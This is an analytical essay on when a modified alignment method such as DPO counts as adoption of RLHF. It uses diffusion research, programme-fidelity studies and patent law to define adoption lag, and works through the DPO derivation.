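# When a modified alignment method counts as adoption of the original proposal

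## The problem of dating a method that changed before it was used

Alignment methods are training procedures meant to make an AI model behave as its developers and users intend. Developers often change a method between the paper that proposed it and the first product that uses it, which makes it hard to say how long the proposal took to reach users. For example, Meta (2024) used direct preference optimization (DPO) as part of the training for Llama 3 Instruct, a chat model it released on 18 April 2024. DPO's inventors posted their paper in May 2023, as Lambert records in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). Counting from that paper, the idea took eleven months to reach users. But DPO has the same goal as an older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and learns from the same kind of data, people's choices between replies. The paper that most writers cite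 for RLHF dates from June 2017, so someone who regards DPO as a reworking of RLHF will conclude that Meta adopted an idea nearly seven years old.

In April, Meta listed DPO as one of four methods used to align Llama 3. Another was proximal policy optimization (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm that RLHF normally uses. According to *Llama 3*, a review of the release in the newsletter Interconnects, DPO was the only addition to Llama 2's alignment recipe. Three months later, Meta's researchers had dropped PPO. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a simpler procedure that includes DPO, and explains that reinforcement learning algorithms tend to be less stable and harder to scale. The July models are therefore a clearer example of the dating problem, because they used DPO without PPO.

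The *parent proposal* is the earlier published idea that a deployed method may descend from, in this case RLHF. A *variant* keeps part of the parent proposal and changes the rest, and a parent and its variants make up a *lineage*. *Adoption* means using a method to train a model that is released to users, so an experiment inside a laboratory does not count. The *adoption lag* is the time from a method's proposal date to its first deployment.

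People who plan or fund alignment research want to know how long ideas typically take to get from paper to product, because the lag affects whether work begun now could reach deployed models in time to matter. Someone who expects very capable systems within three years should put most of the available effort into ideas already in print if the lag is seven years, but still has time to start something new if it is one year. An estimate that varies between one and seven years depending on how the analyst classifies DPO is not much help with that decision.

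Analysts cannot set modification aside as a rare complication. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which announced the company's first product use of its alignment research, warns that developers are less likely to adopt a technique if it makes models worse at tasks people care about. OpenAI had altered its own training procedure to reduce that loss of performance. Commercial pressure of this kind gives developers an ongoing reason to change a method before they ship it.

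### How RLHF works

RLHF normally starts from a language model that developers have already trained to follow requests, using example answers (supervised fine-tuning). In reinforcement learning, this model is called the *policy*, a rule that gives each possible reply a probability. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes two further stages, in which developers fit a reward model to people's preferences and then train the policy to produce replies that the reward model scores highly.

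The data is a set of comparisons. The model produces two or more replies to a prompt, and a person picks the best. Asking for a choice works better than asking for a mark out of ten. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reports that people in early experiments had trouble giving consistent fine-grained scores.

The *reward model* is a second network, often built from the same language model, that takes a prompt $x$ and a reply $y$ and returns a single number $r(x,y)$. Training adjusts it until differences in score predict the human choices, under this rule:

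$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}}$$

Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model, from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. It predicts that people will choose A and B equally often if their scores are equal, and will choose A about 73% of the time if its score is one point higher. Once fitted, the reward model can score replies that no person has read, so the method needs fewer human judgments. In their summarization work, Ziegler and colleagues used 60,000 human judgments to guide two million practice replies.

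Policy training comes next. The policy writes replies to a fresh batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and PPO shifts the policy's probabilities towards the replies that scored well. The cycle then repeats.

Left alone, this loop goes wrong. The reward model is reliable only on text that resembles what it was trained on, and a policy that chases score will drift towards strange replies that the reward model overrates. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the starting model, the *reference model*, and charge the policy for moving away from it:

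$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \rho(x,y)$$

Here $\rho(x,y)$ is the probability that the policy gives the reply, written $\pi(y \mid x)$, divided by the probability that the reference model gives it, written $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the formula penalizes drift from the reference model. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a reply ten times as likely under the policy as under the reference model loses about 0.23 points. Averaged over the policy's replies, the logarithm in this formula is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, so researchers usually call the deduction a KL penalty.

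Later methods depart from this procedure in different places. DPO trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. AI feedback replaces the human judgments with those of a model, which usually works from written principles. Deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method, is for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. It teaches the model the text of a safety specification, a written statement of how the model should behave, and trains it to reason about that text before answering.

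Writers disagree on how much of this the name RLHF covers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) treats direct optimization of a policy from human feedback as RLHF without reward learning, which includes DPO. Lambert lists Llama 3 among the models trained with RLHF and notes that the term is used colloquially for several overlapping approaches. Here "RLHF" means only the two-stage form, in which developers fit a reward model to human comparisons and then train the policy against it. Under the wider usage, Meta's use of DPO for Llama 3 would count as adopting RLHF by definition, regardless of what DPO keeps and what it changes.

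### Where RLHF itself began

Even with the narrow definition, the parent proposal has no agreed date. Lambert names TAMER as one of the first systems with an approach similar to modern RLHF. Knox and Stone presented it in *TAMER* (2008), a paper about letting people train a learning agent without knowing how it learns. A person watches the agent act and gives it numerical rewards. The agent, which played Tetris in their experiments, builds a model of those rewards and chooses the actions it predicts will earn the most. A learned model of human judgment had therefore been published by August 2008. But TAMER's trainers gave scores rather than comparisons. TAMER also lacked most of what reinforcement learning now contributes, because it maximized immediate predicted reward and ignored an action's effect on later states, as *Learning User Preferences via Reinforcement Learning with Spatial Interface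 Valuing* (2019) points out.

Kaufmann and colleagues put the origin of modern RLHF three years later, in 2011, when Akrour et al. and Cheng et al. independently introduced preference-based reinforcement learning. This approach infers the goal from qualitative judgments, such as which of two behaviours is better, instead of from numerical rewards. The two histories differ because the one that starts in 2008 treats a learned reward model as essential, while Kaufmann and colleagues treat learning from preferences as essential. If no ingredient is treated as essential, the search has no natural end. Lambert and colleagues, who were looking for the intellectual roots of preference modelling and not a proposal date, went back to the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662.

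The method is usually dated to 2017, when Christiano, Leike and colleagues published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips of an agent playing an Atari game or controlling a simulated robot. The contractors picked the clip they preferred, a neural network learned to predict their choices, and the agent trained against that network's predictions while the contractors continued to compare new clips. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to specify with a hand-written reward.

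The 2017 paper has all the main parts of the two-stage form, but Christiano and colleagues did not present the design as new. They wrote that their algorithm follows "the same basic approach" as work by Akrour et al. from 2012 and 2014, and named scale as their key contribution. The earlier systems had handled small problems, with at most four degrees of freedom in the continuous ones, and assumed that the reward was a simple function of hand-coded features. The 2017 experiments involved either dozens of degrees of freedom or Atari games with no hand-built features, and needed neural networks for both the policy and the reward. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) likewise classifies the paper among extensions that made existing preference-based methods compatible with deep reinforcement learning. Christiano and his co-authors called their field preference-based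 reinforcement learning, and Kaufmann and colleagues find the term RLHF only in work from 2021 onwards.

The 2017 paper usually treated as RLHF's parent proposal describes its own method as a variant of earlier work. That year is still a reasonable date, because scaling was the hard part and a version that works only on toy problems is a poor candidate for what a developer later adopted. But an analyst who dates RLHF from the scaled-up version has already decided that a large enough modification deserves its own date.

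The method section of the 2017 paper includes no penalty for drifting from a reference model, though every description of RLHF for language models now does. There was little need for one, since agents of that kind normally learn from scratch and have no good starting behaviour to preserve. Ziegler and colleagues added the penalty in September 2019, when they applied the method to language. They built both the policy and the reward model from a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of that year, and asked people to choose the best of four continuations. For simple changes of style, 5,000 such choices produced a model whose text people preferred to the original model's 86% of the time. Summarization went less well. After 60,000 judgments, the models mostly copied whole sentences from the article, perhaps because labelers used copying as a quick sign of accuracy.

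Ziegler and his co-authors credit the KL penalty to papers by Jaques et al. from 2017 and 2019, which belong to a line of work that did not derive from Christiano's. RLHF as developers now practise it therefore has at least two origins, and tracing it to only one is slightly inaccurate. There is a reasonable case for dating the method to 2019, when its parts were first combined on a pretrained language model.

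After that the changes were smaller. Stiennon et al. (2020) switched from choices among four replies to choices between two and concentrated on summarization, as Lambert and colleagues recount. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, then applied the procedure to all kinds of requests that customers were sending to OpenAI. Forty contractors wrote example answers for a supervised first stage and ranked the model's outputs for the reward model. The team also mixed in some of the original pretraining text to stop the policy from losing skills during training. They called the resulting models InstructGPT. Labelers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Ouyang and colleagues claimed no new method and described their work as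 a direct application of RLHF.

### When RLHF reached users

On 27 January 2022, OpenAI made InstructGPT the default on its API, through which outside developers use its models. The company credited RLHF, which it called an existing technique, and said this was the first time its alignment research had gone into a product. The full InstructGPT paper followed in March, so the lag from that paper to deployment would be negative.

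January 2022 is thus the obvious date for first deployment, but it is uncertain. An earlier InstructGPT had been on the API since January 2021, but Ouyang and colleagues mention that OpenAI trained those early versions only on demonstrations, with no comparisons. A bigger problem is that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to the 2022 announcement that the deployed models used a "similar but slightly different training method" from the one described.

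OpenAI later published an index of its models that explained the difference. The index is no longer on its site, but *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reproduces the relevant entries. OpenAI made text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on model outputs that labelers had rated 7 out of 7. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023) describes the same method for its predecessor, text-davinci-001. People still judged outputs, but neither model's final training used reinforcement learning against a reward model. Of the three InstructGPT models, only text-davinci-003, from late November 2022, was trained with PPO and a reward model fitted to human comparisons. ChatGPT came out the same week, and OpenAI said that it was also trained with RLHF.

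For months, outsiders didn't notice that text-davinci-002 had not been trained with RLHF. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that its author had attributed the model's odd habits to RLHF in conversations with dozens of people, none of whom objected. RLHF may still have shaped the model indirectly. According to a commenter on the post, Jan Leike, one of the leaders of the InstructGPT project, said that the top-rated outputs used to train it came from "a mix of previously trained models". If some of those models had themselves gone through RLHF, text-davinci-002 learned by imitation what RLHF had taught them. OpenAI has not published anything that settles whether they had.

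January 2022 is therefore the date when some method in the RLHF lineage first became OpenAI's default. If only the strict two-stage procedure counts, November 2022 has better support. Depending on the start and end dates chosen, RLHF's adoption lag ranges from a little over two years, counting from Ziegler's paper to InstructGPT, to more than fourteen, counting from TAMER to text-davinci-003.

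## Four tests for whether a variant is still the same method

RLHF's lag is so uncertain because people disagree about how much a method can change and still be the same method. Sociologists and programme evaluators had the same disagreement about bus services, classroom teaching and drug-prevention courses long before AI developers did. Their answers only partly apply to AI, but they provide most of what is needed for a set of tests.

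### Re-invention

Diffusion research, the study of how new practices spread, was almost forty years old when Rice and Rogers argued in *Re-invention in the innovation process* (1980) that it should also study how people change an innovation as they take it up. Rogers defined *re-invention* as the degree to which a user changes an innovation "in the process of its adoption and implementation" (quoted in Bui, *What is being Reinvented?*, 2013).

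The field's starting point may explain the delay. Rice and his co-author traced a literature of more than 3,000 titles back to Ryan and Gross's 1943 study of farmers who adopted hybrid corn. Hybrid seed is about as fixed as an innovation can be. Farmers buy it by the bag and would lose much of the extra yield if they replanted the harvest. Each farmer either sows it or doesn't, so each adopter has one adoption date, and a researcher can plot the dates as a curve. If adopters modify an innovation, the curve mixes people who adopted different things.

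A bus service is much easier to alter than a seed. Rice and Rogers used Dial-A-Ride as their case, describing it as a flexible small-bus route that feeds passengers to regular bus lines. *Computer Models for Designing Dial-A-Ride Systems* (1972), by Ford engineers who had designed several such systems, uses the name a little differently, for a door-to-door service in small shared vehicles. According to Oxley's *Big new field for Dial-a-Ride*, the first system opened in Mansfield, Ohio, and about 100 had started within six years. Britain's first, at Abingdon in June 1972, was a single 16-seat van that ran two days a week. Oxley thought it a poor trial of what Dial-a-Ride could do, though it did show that the system was feasible. Dating the arrival of Dial-A-Ride in Britain therefore requires deciding whether the Abingdon service counts as Dial-A-Ride.

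Bui describes two ways of measuring re-invention. One is to list an innovation's core elements, the features researchers believe make it effective, and count how many the adopter changed. Glick and Hays did something like this for laws, looking for provisions that legislators had loosened or added. The other is to measure how far the adopted version departs from the mainstream version its promoters recommend. Both methods produce a quantity, but a lag study requires a yes-or-no classification. A plain count also gives every element the same weight, so replacing PPO with another reinforcement learning algorithm counts as the same amount of change to RLHF as removing the human judgments.

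Re-invention covers only some of the changes that matter for alignment methods, because Rogers defines it as a change made by a user. OpenAI fits that definition when it mixed pretraining text into InstructGPT's training, since it was altering a method it was about to deploy. DPO does not fit, because its inventors published a new procedure that Meta then took up. Rice and Rogers allowed for different sources of change and separated deliberate changes from unintended ones, but they were still describing what happens to an innovation on its way into use. They did not have to decide whether a variant with its own paper and name is still the same method.

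Researchers also disagree about what adopters re-invent. Bui reports that some find changes only in practice, while others find that the underlying concept changes too. The data warehouse, a central store for an organization's records, is a mild example. Its promoters intended it for data mining, but many organizations used it to support decisions or connect their systems. They kept the concept and changed the practice, so whether they adopted "the data warehouse" depends on which of the two the name refers to.

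### How much change a programme can take

When a school or health programme fails, evaluators need to know whether the idea was bad or whether nobody carried it out. CSAP's *Finding the Balance* (2002), a review for the US government's Center for Substance Abuse Prevention, notes that evaluators call it a Type III error to blame a programme that staff never properly implemented. The review uses *fidelity* for how closely what people did matched the components the developer defined, and *adaptation* for any modification, deliberate or accidental. Its example is Life Skills Training, a course for middle-school students. Some schools had time for only six of the eight sessions, and some teachers dropped the relaxation session because they feared losing control of the class.

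For a long time, evaluators rarely checked whether programmes were delivered as designed. *Program integrity in primary and early secondary prevention*, a review of work published between 1980 and 1994, found that only 39 of 162 outcome studies specified a procedure for documenting fidelity. Only 13 of those considered variations in fidelity when analysing the programme's effects.

Hall and Loucks saw in the 1970s that a method's name could spread much more reliably than the practice. *Measuring Implementation in Schools* (Hord, Stiegelbauer and colleagues, 2006), a manual that Hall co-wrote, describes interviews with 400 teachers in three states about team teaching. All of them said they were doing it, but their descriptions differed greatly from school to school, and some of what they described did not serve the goals of team teaching. A parallel study of 350 university staff who used "instructional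 modules" found the same confusion.

The researchers responded with a chart that lists a programme's components and, for each, the variations that teachers actually use, from ideal to worst. In a reading programme, for instance, the vocabulary component might run from a teacher who uses the official text, word walls and a weekly special word to one who uses only her own materials. Some components are *critical*, meaning people must use them for the innovation to count as implemented. The chart-maker can also draw a solid line between acceptable and unacceptable variations, which gives a yes-or-no threshold that a count of changed elements lacks. A teacher can change a great deal within the acceptable variations and still be an adopter, unless she drops even one critical component.

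Researchers still disagree about how much fidelity a variant needs to count as the same method. *Fidelity, not adaptation, is essential for implementation* (2025) argues that fidelity is the minimum required to say one is "using" an innovation at all. It also proposes that, if a list of essential components is right, fidelity scores should correlate with outcomes at 0.70 or better. One of its examples is a family therapy programme for young offenders, with 25 therapists and 427 families. Among youths whose therapists scored in the top fifth for fidelity, 8% reoffended, against 34% in the bottom fifth. Fidelity may not explain the whole difference, because therapists who follow a manual closely may also be better therapists in other ways. The correlation was 0.61 in size, and in a second example, a treatment for insomnia, it was 0.30. Both are below 0.70, so by the paper's own standard neither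 programme has an adequate list of essential components.

Some health researchers, by contrast, think fidelity should be to an intervention's purposes rather than to a list of its parts. Esmail, Barasky and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Comparative Effectiveness Research of Complex Health Interventions*, separate an intervention's *core functions*, the fundamental purposes of its activities, from its *forms*, the details of how staff carry them out. One core function of cognitive behavioural therapy is to train patients in problem-solving and coping skills. Its form includes the number of sessions, the therapist's qualifications, and whether patients meet in a group or online. Esmail and colleagues want fidelity to the functions and would let the forms vary from site to site. They object that defining an intervention by its components assumes that the details produce the effect, when other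 means might work just as well. *Co-production as an Emerging Methodology for Developing School-Based Health Interventions* describes a wider move towards judging fidelity by whether the intended theory of change is at work.

I would not call the two sides as far apart as they sound.

Preserving an intervention's function requires knowing how it works, and when nobody knows, copying its parts is safer. Alignment methods are partly understood. Developers can write down exactly what RLHF computes, but Meta's researchers had to find out by experiment that they could do without PPO.

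### Components, objective, purpose and descent

Two tests come from the fidelity debate. One checks whether the variant has the same parts as the original, and the other checks whether it serves the same purpose. A third test compares what the methods maximize, since many alignment methods maximize a quantity that can be written down. A lag study also needs to test whether the variant descends from the original, because it measures how long an idea takes to get from paper to product. In the examples below, the original proposal is RLHF, and each variant passes one test and fails the other three.

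**Components.** The analyst lists the parent method's essential parts, and a variant passes if it has all of them, even if it adds others. For two-stage RLHF, the list is human comparisons, a reward model fitted to them, and reinforcement learning against that model. Suppose engineers who have never heard of RLHF want badly written messages to test a spam filter. They ask people which of two messages is better written, fit a model to the answers, and use reinforcement learning to train a generator to produce messages that score as low as possible. Their method passes this test, even though it optimizes for the opposite result, solves a different problem, and was not derived from the proposal.

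As the example shows, a list of parts leaves out how they fit together. The more serious objection, which Esmail and colleagues make about therapy, is that a variant fails if it replaces a single part, even with one that does the same job.

**Objective.** A variant passes if it would end at the same policy as the parent, given the same data, starting model and settings, and perfect training. If $J_P(\pi)$ is the quantity that the parent maximizes and $J_V(\pi)$ is the variant's, the condition is

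$$\arg\max_{\pi} J_P(\pi) = \arg\max_{\pi} J_V(\pi)$$

The two formulas may look different as long as the same policy is optimal under both. In RLHF, $J_P$ is the average reward after subtracting the KL penalty. The policy that maximizes it gives each reply its probability under the reference model, multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Physicists have used random sampling since the 1950s to draw states of a gas or liquid with probabilities of this form, with temperature in place of $\beta$ and negative energy in place of reward. Given a reference model and reward scores, such a sampler would draw replies with the probabilities that are optimal under RLHF, but its inventors were studying matter and used neither human comparisons nor reinforcement learning.

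Real training runs stop short of the optimum, so two methods with the same optimum can still produce different models. Developers may also choose a variant because of how it trains the model. Meta's stated reasons for avoiding reinforcement learning algorithms were stability and ease of scaling, neither of which depends on the optimum. The test can also be too strict. OpenAI mixed pretraining text into InstructGPT's training, which shifts the optimum, so on a literal reading InstructGPT was not RLHF. An analyst who wants to avoid that result has to allow small differences and specify how small they must be.

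A variant passes the **purpose** test if it solves the problem the original method was meant to solve. For RLHF, that problem was how to train a system towards a goal that people can recognize but cannot easily write down as a formula. In the early 1990s ALVINN, a Carnegie Mellon University program, learned to steer a van by copying a human driver. Good driving is easier to show than to define, so ALVINN addressed the same kind of problem. But it used neither comparisons nor a reward model, it aimed to match the driver's steering rather than maximize a score, and it came years before any candidate date for RLHF.

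Requiring variants to be later than their parents would exclude ALVINN, but the purpose test would still count later rival methods as variants, because they address the same problem. If a laboratory tried a proposal, found it useless and switched to a rival method, an analyst relying on purpose alone would record the switch as adoption of the abandoned proposal.

**Descent.** A variant passes if its makers built on the parent and would probably not have arrived at the variant without it. Evidence includes their own account, the work they cite, and any code or data they reused. Pelz, who studied how organizations innovate, describes a scale that runs from *origination*, where an organization develops a solution with no prior example, through *adaptation*, where it modifies earlier solutions, to *borrowing*, where it copies one with little change. Only origination fails the descent test. If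 a company took the comparison screens and reward-model code from an RLHF project and turned them into a tool for catching contractors who click at random, the tool would pass, even though it trains no policy, shares no optimum with RLHF and solves a staffing problem.

Ancestry is hard to establish from outside a company, and it has no clear limit. A citation may reflect real influence or only courtesy, and most methods draw on several earlier ones, as RLHF did with its KL penalty. A lag study still needs this test. If a laboratory invented RLHF independently and shipped it, the time since someone else's paper would not measure how long published research takes to reach users. Ancestry is therefore necessary for counting a deployment as adoption, though the contractor tool shows that it is not sufficient.

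### A patent rule for near-copies

Courts have long dealt with variants that differ from the original in one small respect. A patent's claims list the elements of an invention, and a copyist could avoid their literal wording by swapping a single element. Under the *doctrine of equivalents*, a court can still find infringement.

The best-known American case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Graver Tank & Mfg. Co. v. Linde Air Products Co.* (1950). Linde held a patent on welding fluxes that contained silicates of alkaline earth metals. Graver Tank sold a flux with manganese silicate, and manganese is not an alkaline earth metal (Crouch, 2007). The Court still found infringement because the two fluxes did the same work in substantially the same way and with substantially the same result. It took the rule from its earlier decision in *Sanitary Refrigerator Co. v. Winters* (1929), which used the wording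 "substantially the same function in substantially the same way".

The rule works well on small changes to RLHF, such as replacing PPO with another reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO's function is to move the policy towards replies that the reward model scores highly. It samples replies, scores them and adjusts their probabilities, which produces a policy that scores better without straying far from the reference model. An algorithm that samples and scores in the same way but calculates the size of each adjustment differently has the same function, mechanism and result, so a developer who switches to it is still using RLHF.

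Suppose a developer has the policy write sixteen replies to every request and shows the user the one the reward model scores highest. This has the same function as PPO and may have a similar result, but it works in a different way because it doesn't train the policy. Under the patent rule, choosing the best of sixteen is therefore not equivalent to PPO.

Crouch notes that American courts now apply the comparison element by element. Each element needs its own counterpart, and overall resemblance cannot make up for a missing one. For DPO, someone has to identify what performs the reward model's function. German courts also ask whether a skilled reader would have realized, at the patent's priority date, that the variant has the same effect. That is a good way to separate routine substitutions from discoveries. For example, anyone able to follow the 2019 paper on language models would have known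 that other reinforcement learning algorithms could replace PPO.

The law also has a rule for the reverse situation. In *Westinghouse v. Boyden Power Brake*, Boyden's train brake arguably matched the wording of Westinghouse's claim, but the Supreme Court found no infringement because the brake worked on a different principle. By that reasoning, the spam engineers' generator would not count as RLHF even though it has all of RLHF's parts, because it runs them backwards.

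Patent law has two limits as a model. It does not test whether a variant was derived from the original, since someone who independently invents a patented device still infringes. Judges also start from claims, a list of elements that the inventor wrote and an examiner approved. Alignment papers contain no such list, so the analyst has to write one, and its wording can determine whether a variant counts as the same method.

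### How the description of the parent decides the verdict

Whether a variant of RLHF counts as the same method depends heavily on how the method is worded. The table gives three statements of the method, at different levels of generality, and applies each to systems from RLHF's history.

| Level | Statement of RLHF | Admits | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific | People compare a language model's replies. Developers fit a reward model to the comparisons and train the policy against it with PPO and a KL penalty. | The 2019 language experiments; InstructGPT as its 2022 paper describes it | The 2017 Atari and robot agents |
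| Intermediate | People compare a system's outputs. Developers fit a reward model to the comparisons and train a policy against it by reinforcement learning. | All of the above, plus the 2017 agents | TAMER; text-davinci-002; DPO |
| General | Developers use people's judgments of a system's outputs to train it. | All of the above, plus TAMER, text-davinci-002 and DPO | The January 2021 InstructGPT models, which learned from demonstrations alone |

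The fewer conditions a description contains, the more methods can fit it. An analyst can therefore reach the verdict they want by deleting conditions until the deployed system counts as adoption, or by adding them until it counts as a new method. Changing a single word may be enough. For example, the intermediate statement excludes AI feedback because it begins with "People", but would include it if it began with "Judges".

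How the parent method is described affects more than the components test. "Train a system towards goals that people cannot write down" and "make AI behave well" are both fair accounts of RLHF's purpose, but deliberative alignment fits the second much more easily. The result of the objective test depends on whether the KL penalty is counted as part of the parent. Appealing to core functions doesn't avoid the problem, because a function can also be described too broadly. For example, if the function of cognitive behavioural therapy is to teach coping skills, many evening classes would count as therapy.

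A description of a proposal should fit the proposal's own experiments. The specific statement is too narrow because it excludes the 2017 paper. A description should also exclude earlier published work, since otherwise it leaves out what the proposal added. The general statement is too broad because it fits TAMER, from 2008.

Strictly speaking, the intermediate statement also fails, because it fits the earlier work by Akrour et al. The 2017 paper added scale, so an accurate description has to mention neural networks for both the policy and the reward. Adding this condition doesn't change later verdicts, because every language model in the lineage meets it. Without it, though, an analyst would have to look for the original proposal in 2012 or earlier.

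### Who decides what is essential

The proposers, the people who later use the method, or the person measuring the lag could choose the description. In Hord and colleagues' manual, a developer, user, researcher or evaluator may call a component critical, and the choice may change as implementation proceeds. That flexibility suits a school that wants to improve its teaching, but it makes measurement harder because a change in the core can turn last year's adopters into non-adopters even if they are still doing the same thing.

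The proposers' text is public and dated, so nobody can adjust it to suit a later result. But proposers don't yet know which parts of their method matter, as the absence of a KL penalty from the 2017 paper shows. They also have their own interests. According to CSAP's review, a programme's creator has a stake in the purity of the model. Researchers who publish a variant have the opposite stake, in making it look new.

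Users know more about what they can safely drop, but their use of a name is poor evidence that a variant is still the same method. All 400 of Hall and Loucks's teachers said they taught in teams. Dozens of people who discussed text-davinci-002 accepted that it was an RLHF model.

The person measuring can at least apply one standard to every case, which neither proposers nor users will do. But this person also sees the lags that each standard produces, which could bias the choice of standard. A panel would help reduce that risk. *The core functions and forms paradigm throughout EPIS* describes researchers who used a formal consensus procedure to decide which functions their programme on childhood adversity and obesity had to include, and then refined the list over several rounds. Experiments can help too. Hord and colleagues required either empirical evidence or the agreement of a developer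 or other authority before anyone drew the line between acceptable and unacceptable variations. In machine learning the natural evidence is an ablation, in which researchers remove one part of a method and see whether the results still hold. However, a part can be unnecessary for the results and still be what the proposers were proposing.

In the most defensible procedure, the analyst takes the core from the proposers' text, words it so that it passes the two checks above, and publishes it before looking at any deployed system. Evidence from later users can correct the list of essential parts if an ablation shows that one of them does nothing, but what those users call their methods is not a reason to change it. The analyst then repeats the exercise with a narrower and a broader description of the core. If the verdict changes, the method's adoption lag is a range.

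## Direct preference optimization: the same goal reached by another procedure

DPO drops two of the three parts that define two-stage RLHF, the reward model and the reinforcement learning, so it would count as a new method if judged by its parts alone. However, *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives it from RLHF's own objective and presents it as a way to "solve the standard RLHF problem". If DPO does solve that problem, a developer who switches to it gets the model that RLHF would have produced, with less computation, and it is awkward to say that this developer has given up the older idea. Whether it does is mostly a mathematical question, so the answer depends largely on the derivation.

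### The derivation

The second stage of RLHF looks for the policy with the highest average reward after the penalty for drifting from the reference model. For a prompt $x$ and a reply $y$, let $s_\pi(x,y)$ be the logarithm of the ratio between the reply's probability under the policy $\pi$ and its probability under the reference model. The quantity to maximize is then

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\, r(x,y) - \beta\, s_\pi(x,y) \,\big]$$

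where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over replies that the policy writes. An exact formula gives the best policy:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the sum of $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ over every possible reply, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Written in terms of $\pi^*$, the objective $J$ equals $\beta \log Z(x)$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$. $Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical. So $J$ is highest when $\pi$ is $\pi^*$.

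Researchers knew this formula well before 2023, and Rafailov and his co-authors credit it to earlier work. It was of little direct use for training because computing $Z(x)$ requires a sum over every possible reply, which is infeasible. RLHF instead uses reinforcement learning to approach the optimum by trial and error.

DPO uses the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

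$$r(x,y) = \beta\, s_{\pi^*}(x,y) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

In words, a reply's reward depends on how much more likely the optimal policy makes it than the reference model does, plus an amount that is the same for all replies to that prompt. The Bradley–Terry model predicts people's choices from the difference between two rewards, so the shared amount cancels, and the troublesome sum disappears with it:

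$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\Big( \beta\,\big[ s_{\pi^*}(x,A) - s_{\pi^*}(x,B) \big] \Big)$$

The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns a difference in score into a probability. This equation links human choices to the optimal policy with no reward in between. It remains only to put the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$ and adjust it until it predicts the recorded choices as well as possible. Writing $y_w$ for the reply a person chose and $y_l$ for the one they rejected, the loss to minimize is

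$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big( \beta\,\big[ s_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_w) - s_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_l) \big] \Big)\Big]$$

RLHF and DPO produce the same policy in a simple example. Suppose there are only two possible replies, A and B, the reference model gives each a probability of 50%, people prefer A 73% of the time, and $\beta$ is 0.5. RLHF first fits a reward model, which scores A about one point higher than B. The optimal policy for that reward makes A $e^{1/0.5}$, or about 7.4, times as likely as B, so A has a probability of 88%. DPO fits the policy directly, so that 0.5 times the log of the ratio of A's probability to B's predicts the 73% preference. That log must be about 2, which also gives A a probability of 88%.

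For each comparison, a training step needs the probabilities of the chosen and rejected replies under both the policy and the reference model. The step raises the probability of the chosen reply relative to the rejected one, most strongly for pairs that the policy ranks in the wrong order. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a naive version without this weighting, the language model could degenerate.

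### What DPO keeps and what it removes

DPO keeps RLHF's human comparisons, Bradley–Terry model, reference model and parameter $\beta$. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists the same preference model for both methods and describes the KL penalty as explicit in RLHF and implicit in DPO.

DPO removes the separate reward model and reinforcement learning. A less obvious difference is that DPO in its original form trains the policy only on replies already in the dataset, often written by another model, whereas in RLHF the policy keeps generating new replies for the reward model to score.

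DPO still has a form of reward model. The quantity $\beta\, s_{\pi_\theta}(x,y)$ is a score that anyone can compute for any reply, and the paper's subtitle is "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model". Rafailov and colleagues proved that this form can represent any reward function consistent with the Bradley–Terry model, apart from shifts that affect all replies to a prompt equally. Such shifts change neither the predicted choices nor the optimal policy. In their experiments, with models of up to six billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than PPO did and matched or beat it on summarization and single-turn dialogue.

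### When the two methods reach the same policy

The derivation assumes that the policy can assign any probabilities to the replies to each prompt, as if it were a table with a separate adjustable entry for every prompt and reply. A real language model has far fewer parameters than such a table would have entries, so it cannot represent every policy, and a reward model likewise cannot represent every reward function.

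In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) compared RLHF and DPO, assuming unlimited data and perfect training. They judged the resulting policies by the true reward minus the KL penalty.

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can represent the optimum** | Equal: both reach the optimum | DPO is at least as good |
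| **Policy cannot** | RLHF is at least as good | Either can be better |

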